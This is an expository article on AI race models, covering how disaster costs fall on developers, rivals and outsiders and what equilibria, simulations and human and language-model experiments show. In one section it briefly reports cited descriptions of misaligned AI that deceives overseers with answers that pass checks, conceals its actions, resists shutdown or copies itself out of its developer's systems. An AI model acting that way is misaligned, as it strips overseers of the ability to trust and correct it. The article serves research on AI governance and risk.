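# Who bears the cost of an AI catastrophe in race models

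## What a race model is and who can bear the cost of a disaster

A race model is a small mathematical game in which competitors try to reach a prize first and can move faster by taking less care. Economists have long studied patent races, in which firms spend money to be first with an invention. Race models of artificial intelligence (AI) add the possibility that haste can cause a disaster. The competitors are usually companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and sometimes states.

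Researchers use such games partly because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of the race for "AI supremacy", gives the lack of data as its reason for building a model. A model's conclusions are only as good as its assumptions, and the assumption about who gets hurt in a disaster is easy to miss because it often takes up a single line in a long paper.

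### The parts of the game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a race model that other researchers have since extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how fast it could go with no precautions, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as hoped, and one minus that level is the probability of disaster.

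A team with a capability of 0.9 that picks a safety level of 0.8 scores 0.1, while a rival with a capability of 0.7 that picks 0.5 scores 0.2. The weaker team wins, and its AI has an even chance of causing a disaster.

The safety level represents safety effort, the care a developer takes before deploying a system, which slows its progress. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that a careful company has to test its systems, curate its data and study how the product might affect people, using money and staff that could have helped it finish sooner. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) likewise treats the choice as one of dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the resource is computing power, which a company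 divides among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer.

The prize is what the winner gains by arriving first, such as profit, market leadership or strategic power. An early company can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But being first isn't always an advantage, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and wait to see what regulators do. Askell and colleagues point this out and therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario, not a forecast. The race may also have no end, with companies continuing to compete to stay ahead.

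In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single draw at the end determines whether the disaster happens. Other models spread the danger over time using a hazard, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the later months only matter if the earlier ones passed safely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the hazard depends on how far the leading firm's technology exceeds a safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research.

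To predict how the competitors will behave, modellers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two equally capable developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful, which carries no risk of disaster, or hasty, which carries a 20% risk. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is hasty, that one is certain to win. The loser gets nothing, and neither developer gets anything if there is a disaster.

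If both developers are careful, each can expect 50. If one of them switches to haste, it wins for certain and can expect 80. If both are hasty, each can expect only 40, but neither will go back to being careful alone, because it would then lose for certain and get nothing. So both are hasty in equilibrium, although both would be better off if both were careful.

The example depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. A disaster costs the developer exactly as much as an ordinary defeat.

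### Three bearers of one disaster

A real disaster can harm the developer whose system caused it (the responsible developer), that developer's rivals, or outsiders who had no part in the race.

Suppose an AI system causes $100 billion of harm. The responsible developer loses $10 billion because customers leave, a data centre is out of action and a regulator imposes a fine. A rival that did nothing wrong also loses $10 billion, perhaps because a frightened government bans the technology for everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) mentions such a ban as something that could make a disaster hit all firms equally. The remaining $80 billion of harm falls on households, hospitals and businesses that depended on whatever broke.

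Most race models leave out some of these losses. *To regulate or not* puts the risk only on the developer that cut corners, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a more recent race game, applies the setback only to the winner or tied winners. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same zero payoff after a disaster, whoever caused it. The disaster also hits every competitor in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, but neither paper counts the 80 that falls on outsiders. Gan acknowledges that the paper's benchmark for good coordination is what would be best for the labs jointly, which may not be best for society.

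Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. Failing brakes endanger the car's buyers, who can punish the maker by shopping elsewhere, but also pedestrians, who were never customers. Companies have weaker reasons to prevent harm to people who don't buy from them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as open to the same market failure, particularly when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that AI firms keep large private gains without bearing the full social costs, among which it counts catastrophic risk.

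An externality includes harm to rivals as well as to people outside the race. For the responsible developer in the example, the externality is 90, made up of the rival's 10 and the outsiders' 80. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger its speed adds. In Gan's usage, the other labs bear the rest. External harm, in the narrower sense of harm to people outside the race, is 80.

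The split should also show who ends up bearing the cost, which may not be whoever was harmed first. If a court made the responsible developer pay the outsiders 30, the same disaster would divide into 40, 10 and 50, with the total harm unchanged.

### Share, own loss, and the cost of losing anyway

People mix up three quantities when they argue about how much a developer has to fear. The internalized share is the fraction of the total harm that falls on the responsible developer, which in the example is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The own loss is the internalized share multiplied by the total harm, which gives 10. The third quantity is the own loss as a multiple of the prize, which shows how large the loss is compared with what the developer could win. If the prize is worth 20, the own loss is half a prize.

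How much a disaster deters a developer also depends on what the developer would lose anyway if a rival won. Suppose it would lose 7, in customers and staff, if a rival won safely. Relative to its position today, winning safely is worth plus 20, a rival's safe victory minus 7, and causing a disaster minus 10. For the developer, the disaster is only 3 worse than being beaten. A developer that expects to be beaten unless it hurries will think mostly about that 3 and little about the 100.

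The three quantities can move independently, as some invented disasters show:

| Disaster | Responsible developer | Rival | Outsiders | Internalized share | Own loss, in prizes | Extra loss compared with a rival's safe victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, hurts only its maker | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Larger, falls mostly on outsiders | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10% | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ten times larger again, same split | 100 | 100 | 800 | 10% | 5 | 93 |

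The responsible developer loses the same amount in the small disaster as in the middle one, so a purely selfish company would pay the same to avoid either, even though the middle one does ten times as much total harm. The largest disaster has the same internalized share as the middle one, but the developer loses five prizes instead of half of one. You therefore learn little about a disaster from the internalized share alone or from the developer's own loss alone.

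Armstrong and colleagues use a single number, enmity, to measure how bad a rival's safe victory is for a developer, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the developer's own loss in a disaster is 10, winning is 30 better than a disaster and 27 better than a rival's victory, so enmity is 27/30, or 0.9. If its own loss is 100, winning is 120 better than a disaster, and enmity drops to 27/120, or about 0.23. Enmity drops in this example because the disaster is worse, even though the developer dislikes its rival exactly as much as before.

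### When a disaster kills everyone

The difference between own loss and internalized share matters most for extinction, where it is also easiest to overlook. Extinction would destroy the company and kill its owners and staff, so its own loss is total, and people often assume that nobody would gamble with a disaster that kills them too.

Extinction would kill a developer's own people, but it would also kill everyone else. If a developer has 5,000 people in a world of 8 billion, and harm is counted in lives, the internalized share, meaning the part of the harm that falls on the developer, is about one part in 1.6 million. A shortcut that adds one chance in a thousand of extinction then adds 5 expected deaths inside the company and about 8 million outside it. Counting future generations, whom Askell and colleagues list among those with no way to penalize a company, would make the share smaller.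 Once a disaster has taken everything a developer has, any further harm falls entirely on other people.

Whether the 5 expected deaths deter the company from taking the shortcut depends on what it hopes to gain. People do accept small risks to their lives for money, status or a cause. AI Impacts argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that the expected personal harm from running such a risk can be small next to the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually strongly about humanity's future. Coordination problems further weaken the incentive to hold back, since one developer's restraint may not prevent the disaster if others carry on. Askell and colleagues make the same point more cautiously in a footnote, saying that a company will not treat a safety failure as somebody else's problem if it also harms the company or its customers, but could still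 give it too little weight.

### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

How the harm from a disaster is divided among the three bearers probably depends on what causes it. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the routes to harm mainly by who, if anyone, intends it.

In an accident, which they call a "mistake", a system fails without anyone intending harm. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. In misuse, a person uses a system to do harm, as when a hacker gets an AI's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It might give its overseers confident answers that pass their checks, even though it has information showing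 that the answers are wrong. Bengio and colleagues add that a misaligned system might conceal what it is doing or resist being shut down.

The boundaries between the three categories are loose. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's computers, which is both misalignment and misuse. Other harms fit none of the categories. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the example of AI upsetting nuclear deterrence, which could happen without anyone misusing a system or any system failing. An internalized share is hard to define in such a case because there may be no responsible developer to assign it to.

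Even in simpler cases, the responsible developer could be any of several parties. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for AI harm is spread over the company that built the model, the firms that built products on it, the organisations that deployed those products and the users. Race models generally omit this and assume that one developer wins and its system either causes a disaster or doesn't.

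### What sharing the loss might do

Researchers disagree about whether developers take more care when a disaster would also hurt their rivals, partly because "sharing" the harm can mean two things. Suppose a disaster would cause its developer a loss of 10 and harm nobody else. Sharing could mean that a rival loses 10 as well, which leaves the developer's own loss unchanged. It could also mean that the two split the original loss and each lose 5, which halves both the developer's loss and the reason for care that this loss provides.

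On the hopeful view, a shared danger gives competitors a reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues list "shared downside" among the factors that make cooperation more likely, because each company has more to gain from cooperating when the result of nobody taking care is worse for everyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the idea to states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that the danger makes the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Many people instead picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two developers in the example above, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. A trust dilemma has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race, and the difficulty is reaching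 the first.

A sceptic can answer that the shared loss does not affect the decision. If a developer believes that its rivals will run the same risk whatever it does, it expects to face that risk whether it hurries or waits, so only the prize differs between the two choices.

A more pessimistic argument is that when a disaster would hurt everyone, a developer that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's has an additional reason to win the race. If it loses, it misses the prize and is still exposed to the winner's mistakes. It would be safe from those mistakes if a disaster hurt only the developer that caused it.

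## Models where only the careless developer suffers

Under private risk, a disaster harms only the developer responsible for it. *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts (revised 2020), builds a race model on this assumption. Several later papers reuse the model, and researchers have since had people and language models play a version of it.

### How the model works

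Two developers race to complete W rounds of work and win a prize B. In each round, each developer chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and completes one round's worth of work, while UNSAFE costs nothing and completes s rounds' worth, where s is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, a developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes a 100-round race in about 67 rounds. The first developer to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together.

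Each round, the developers also divide a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The paper mostly sets b at 4, c at 1 and s at 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 2 each, pay 1 each for safety and keep 1. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and its safe rival keeps 0.6 after paying for safety. If both are unsafe, each earns 2.

A developer that is unsafe in every round has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that probability. The disaster wipes out everything the careless developer has earned in the race, including the prize, but the developer's rival loses nothing. The full model also includes a chance in each round that somebody discovers the unsafe work, and the careless developer then earns nothing from the market that round. The examples below set that chance to zero.

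Developers in this model copy each other's strategies rather than working out their best move. A population of 100 developers meets in pairs. Now and then, one developer compares its average earnings per round with another's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely the first is to switch to the other's strategy. The three strategies are always SAFE, always UNSAFE, and a conditional strategy that starts SAFE and then repeats whatever the rival did in the previous round. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The researchers calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

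Copying successful developers is a reasonable assumption for an industry with many firms and product launches, but less so for a race that a handful of companies run once, because they can't look back at many earlier racers to see who did well.

### The case for private risk

The paper defends the assumption only briefly. It accepts that a disaster could also affect other developers and society, but says that the threat is greater for the disaster's creator. It cites two works for this, both odd sources for a claim about setbacks that stay mostly with one firm. The first is Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a disaster hits every team equally. The second is Pamlin and Armstrong's report *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, which is about dangers to civilisation or even to all human life.

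The same four researchers argue this more fully in a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). They contrast AI with climate change, where everybody suffers if the group misses its target, and say that the risk from AI falls more on individual developers or users. They compare the AI race to the race for a new drug, in which a company might cut corners in its clinical trials. That company may end up with a drug it can't sell, while its rivals keep theirs. But patients may already have taken the drug. They are outside the race, like the users of an AI system, and if the drug hurts them, the company isn't the only one to bear the loss.

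The assumption is most plausible for ordinary commercial failures. A company releases a product too early, it doesn't work, and customers leave for a competitor. Nobody else loses much, and the competitor may gain.

Starting from private risk also helps isolate individual incentives, as Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) point out in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. If developers cut corners even when they bear the whole loss themselves, the reason can't be that others bear it.

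However, "the whole loss" is quite small in this model. In a disaster, the developer loses what it won in the race but nothing it owned beforehand, so a careless winner ends up with zero. A careful developer that loses a short race also ends up with almost nothing, so in this model too, a disaster is hardly worse for a developer than losing the race.

### Two thresholds in a short race

In a short race the prize matters far more than the market income. With W at 100 and B at 10,000, the prize works out at 100 per round for a safe developer that wins it alone, while the whole market is worth only 4 per round. Leaving out these small sums, a developer's average earnings per round with s at 1.5 are:

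| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 50 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | 150 × (1 − p_r) | 75 × (1 − p_r) |

An unsafe developer that beats a safe one gets 150 per round rather than 100, because it collects the same prize in two-thirds the time.

To find out when safety is better for the developers jointly, compare two safe developers with two unsafe ones. Safety is better if 50 is more than 75 × (1 − p_r), which is true when p_r exceeds 0.33. For any speed gain, the condition is that 1 is more than s × (1 − p_r), or:

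p_r > 1 − 1/s

This threshold depends heavily on counting earnings per round. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but might lose it, so if the model counted earnings per race, they would be worse off than the safe pair at any p_r above zero. Getting a prize sooner has some value, since a company can move on to the next race. But the formula makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time worth 50% more, which is a lot for a race that happens once.

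The second threshold is about which strategy spreads. In a large population, the strategy that copying favours is the one that earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Game theorists call this risk dominance. Always SAFE averages 25, from 50 and 0. Always UNSAFE averages 112.5 × (1 − p_r), from 150 and 75. Safety comes out ahead only when p_r exceeds 0.78. In general:

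p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 arises because an unsafe developer gets a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one, three halves in total, while a safe developer gets only one half.

This test differs from the one for an equilibrium. If everyone is safe, a developer that switches alone sees its payoff go from 50 to 150 × (1 − p_r), so it loses by switching once p_r exceeds 0.67. If p_r is 0.7, no developer would gain by abandoning safety on its own, but copying and occasional random trials still lead the population to unsafe play most of the time.

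The researchers divide short races into three zones. When s is 1.5, races with p_r below 0.33 are in the innovation zone, where unsafe play spreads and the developers jointly earn more from it. Races between 0.33 and 0.78 are in the dilemma zone, where unsafe play still spreads but the developers would all earn more if they were safe. Races above 0.78 are in the compliance zone, where safe play spreads and is better for the developers. In the simulations, always UNSAFE takes over at a p_r of 0.6, and the safe and conditional strategies take over at 0.9.

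The conditional strategy doesn't sustain safe development in the dilemma zone, although similar strategies often sustain cooperation in other repeated games. A developer that is safe for one round against an unsafe rival falls half a round behind. It can match its rival's speed from then on, but it never catches up, so it loses the whole prize.

More competitors make things worse. In a race among five teams, a careful team gets a fifth of the prize, and only if the other four are careful too. A single careless team among four careful ones gets all of it. The first threshold stays where it was, but the second becomes 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where N is the number of teams and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. With five teams and s at 1.5, it is 0.94. The formulas give these values for other speed gains:

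| Speed gain s | Safety is jointly better above | Copying selects safety above (two teams) | Copying selects safety above (five teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Even though only the careless developer suffers, the chance of losing everything must reach 94% in a race between five teams before copying favours care.

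### Long races and the conditional strategy

The results change if the prize is far away. With W at 1,000,000, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the developers earn almost all their income from the market. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − p_r) each, so the pair earns more if both are safe once p_r exceeds 0.5.

The conditional strategy now does well. It loses a little in the first round against an unsafe rival and earns the same 2 per round afterwards. The payoff table in *To regulate or not* also gives the conditional developer no risk of disaster in this case, even though it is unsafe in every round after the first. The follow-up by Han and colleagues ties the risk to the winning team's unsafe choices, and the conditional developer finishes second.

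With this advantage, the conditional strategy outcompetes always UNSAFE once p_r exceeds 0.25. When p_r is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers can therefore be more careful than is good for their joint earnings, and the researchers suggest that policy should promote risk-taking in that range.

### What happens when the rival loses too

The researchers check in the paper's supporting information whether their results depend on private risk. They let a disaster also destroy a fraction gamma of what a safe rival has earned. A gamma of 0 is private risk, and they call a gamma of 1 collective risk.

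In short races, the safe developer has already lost the prize to its careless rival, so it has only its market income of 0.6 per round left to lose. Taking that away as well barely changes either threshold.

In long races a larger gamma slightly favours unsafe play, because the safe or conditional developer now shares the loss, and others are less inclined to copy it when it loses. With the numbers above, the point at which the conditional strategy beats always UNSAFE rises from 0.25 with no shared loss to 0.33 when gamma is 0.5 and to 0.5 when gamma is 1. Safety also becomes jointly better at 0.5, so the researchers count the rise to that point as an improvement in welfare. Developers no longer hold back when haste would leave them jointly better off.

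Varying gamma is a limited test of whether it matters who bears the harm from a disaster, because gamma changes only the rival's loss. The careless developer loses everything it has won at every value of gamma. In the short race, the internalized share of the harm also barely changes. At a gamma of 1, a careless winner stands to lose about 152 per round and its safe rival 0.6, so the winner still bears more than 99% of the harm.

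Changing the developer's own loss has a much bigger effect. If a careless developer keeps half of its winnings after a disaster, both thresholds for the short race double. Safety becomes jointly better at a disaster probability of 0.67 instead of 0.33. Copying would select safety only above 1.56, so developers would stay careless even if disaster were certain.

The test also omits the harm careless developers could do to each other, because gamma applies only to safe rivals. When both developers are unsafe, neither loses anything if the other's system fails. If the two risks were instead independent and either disaster wiped out both developers, two careless developers would keep their winnings with probability (1 − p_r)². With s at 1.5, safety would then be jointly better when p_r is above 0.18, and copying would select it when p_r is above 0.71, down from 0.33 and 0.78. This shared loss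 would favour care in short races because careless developers would do worse when they met each other.

### Whose welfare the zones measure

The biggest problem with the innovation zone is that it leaves out everyone except the developers. The paper says that AI should benefit both developers and interested users, but it calculates social welfare as the developers' average payoff. When it describes unsafe development as the preferred collective outcome, the collective is the companies in the race.

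A small harm to outsiders can reverse this conclusion. In a short race with s at 1.5 and p_r at 0.2, well inside the innovation zone, two unsafe developers together earn 120 per round and two safe ones earn 100. Over the 67 rounds that the unsafe race lasts, the difference comes to about 1,300, or 13% of the prize. Each unsafe developer has a 20% chance of a disaster, so a race produces 0.4 disasters on average. Outsiders therefore lose more than the developers gain if each disaster does them harm worth more than a third of the prize, and a catastrophe would do far more harm than that.

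The model also leaves out benefits to outsiders. People gain from speed when they get a useful medicine or a better search engine sooner, and counting those gains would enlarge the innovation zone. Leaving them out may well matter more than leaving out harms to outsiders when products can fail only in minor ways, but almost certainly not when they can cause a catastrophe.

This matters because the paper bases policy advice on its zones. It warns that rules enforcing safety in the innovation zone would destroy welfare. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, published in The Conversation, brought the general idea to a wider audience and suggested that reluctance to regulate AI may be justified.

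Later versions of the model share the limitation that only the risk-taker loses from a disaster. Han and colleagues let careful developers punish careless ones by slowing them down, which also slows the punishers. Punishment strong enough to stop both makes safety win throughout the dilemma zone, but the researchers warn that punishment can also lead to over-regulation. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place the developers in a network. When a few developers have many more connections than the rest, unsafe play becomes less common in almost all of the conditions they simulate, and they conclude that there is less need for regulation. In both papers, "over-regulation" and "less need" therefore refer to the interests of developers.

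### How people respond to a private loss

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race with private risk. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company and chose SAFE or UNSAFE in every round, with the same payoffs as in the example above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2). SAFE moved a player forward one step, and UNSAFE moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

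Only a player who finished ahead or level faced a random draw for disaster. The chance of disaster was the proportion of rounds in which that player had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who lost the draw lost everything they had earned in the race. A player who finished behind kept their earnings from each round, no matter how often they had chosen UNSAFE.

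Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would choose UNSAFE less often with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but from the second round onwards, players chose it 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time.

It is hard to say how much of that eight-point gap is due to the risk. The gap is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in a regression that accounts for the players' nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

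People responded far less to the private loss than the theory predicts. The version of the copying model that *Humans Are More Diverse* uses as a benchmark predicts that unsafe play drops from 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to about 2% when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han can match the human data better only if they assume that payoffs weakly influence which strategies people copy.

A rival's behaviour was a better predictor of players' choices. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play. When both players had just chosen SAFE, those who were ahead were less likely to choose UNSAFE, but this result is significant only in the analysis that includes each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern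 tends to reverse. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

### How language models respond

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares 340 of the human players with seven language models, with 60 records of play from each model. Over the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

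The paper breaks down unsafe play for five of the models by the maximum risk. The human figures in the first row come from Fernández Domingos and Han.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
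| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as their own loss became more likely, and the two GPT models showed no clear response. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing UNSAFE almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Each model figure in the table comes from only ten races, so small differences don't mean much.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but answered only 17% of the questions about expected payoffs correctly. Changing the prompt to describe the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A real company could respond to a real loss very differently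 from any of these models.

Neither experiment includes a disaster that hurts a rival or a bystander, as both papers acknowledge. To test shared risk, researchers would need to keep the careless player's loss fixed and vary what the other player loses. Players might well behave differently if the risk were shared, because when it is private they can avoid the disaster by coming second.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is always unsafe wins 118.4 points against a player using the conditional strategy, but has only a 10% chance of keeping them, so its expected payoff is 11.8. The conditional player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 for certain. If the winner's disaster wiped out both players, the conditional player's expected payoff would fall to 1.7, because coming second would no longer protect it.

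## Models where everyone suffers and developers still race

Under shared risk, a disaster harms every competitor, whoever caused it. This may make developers more careful, but it also removes the protection that a developer would get under private risk by holding back and coming second. In several models developers still race, sometimes even when each of them would be better off if nobody built the technology.

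### How much safety the teams give up

Most of this work starts from the model that Armstrong and colleagues released as a technical report in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI works. If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, but if it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

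Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is small, the teams are close enough that a slight cut in safety can decide the race, but when μ is large, the gaps are usually too large for any team to close by taking fewer precautions.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All n teams are then in the same position, so in the relevant equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n.

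If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. It can expect s if it wins, but only s(1 − e) if a rival with the same safety level wins. Winning is therefore worth se more than losing, and the cut brings an expected gain of ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, or:

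s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 0.5, each team picks a safety level of 0.25, and the probability of disaster is 75%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.125, a quarter of the 0.5 it would get if both chose complete safety. But complete safety isn't stable, because either team could gain by lowering its level. If it went from 1 to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 68%, and its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.61.

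With μ still at 0.5, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

Additional teams make the race more dangerous. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but with more rivals the team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose from making its own AI more dangerous.

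Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions saves little time, which corresponds to a higher μ in the model.

### When defeat is as bad as disaster

At an enmity of 1, a team that loses the race gets 0 whether the winner's AI works or causes a disaster. It therefore has no reason to care how safe its rival is, or to let the rival win, even though the rival's disaster would hurt it too. It is restrained only by the chance of causing a disaster itself if it wins, which it would also face under private risk.

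To see how sharing the disaster affects safety, suppose instead that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing and the losers with 1 − e, just as if the winner's AI had worked. Winning is then worth s − (1 − e) more than losing, and the same reasoning as before gives an equilibrium safety level of μ/n + 1 − e, capped at 1.

At an enmity of 1 this formula also gives 0.25 for the two teams, so sharing the disaster changes nothing. At an enmity of 0.5 the teams choose a safety level of 0.75 under private risk but only 0.5 under shared risk. Sharing the disaster therefore doubles its probability from 25% to 50%, even though the responsible team loses the same amount in both cases. The loser always gets a payoff of 0.5 under private risk, but under shared risk it gets this only if the winner's AI works. That makes losing worse, so teams give up more safety to avoid it.

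Whether an enmity of 1 is plausible depends on who is racing and for what. A start-up that would go bankrupt either way might be indifferent between a rival's success and an industry-wide ban. People choosing between a rival's success and their own deaths are much less likely to be indifferent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out.

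Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a model of superintelligence must allow for a disaster much worse than defeat. Otherwise it treats losing control of the technology as no worse than living under a rival's supremacy. A worse disaster means lower enmity. In the earlier example, a team's own loss of five times the prize brought enmity down to about 0.23, and at that level both teams in the race above would choose complete safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large enough shared disaster can therefore deter developers, as long as they believe it would be far worse than losing.

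Roussel and colleagues still find conditions under which racing is the only stable outcome. In their game, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states judge the harm from a catastrophe to be below a certain threshold, each races whatever it expects the other to do. This is most likely when the states are nearly level, because cutting corners can then decide who wins.

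### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a version where each team knows its own capability and another where each team knows everybody's. In the example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 0.5, either kind of knowledge raises the probability of disaster from 75% to 83%.

When the teams know everything, the most capable team chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader picks 0.4. To catch up, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a working AI worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 40% chance of living with a rival's working AI, which is worth 0.5 to it. Both options have an expected payoff of 0.2, so it gains nothing by catching up. If the lead were only 0.05, the leader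 would have to cut its safety level to 0.1 to keep the second team from gaining by catching up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revisit the question with states that compete over a dangerous military technology whose failure would hurt all of them. In their model, states that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. They conclude that public information is less dangerous than private information, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues' model is highly decisive because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, more decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves.

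### How the disaster cancels out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a worse disaster makes developers more careful. In the game Tan analyzes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026), however, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when developers deploy.

Two players, whom Tan mostly thinks of as the United States and China, are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. The game has five quantities:

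- V is the economic value of AGI, which changes over time.
- π is the probability that the deployed AGI is safe.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each player.
- I is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.
- S is the follower's share of the value if the AGI is safe.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The payoffs from leading and following both include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, so this term cancels when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. Leading is better than following if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, whatever the value of D.

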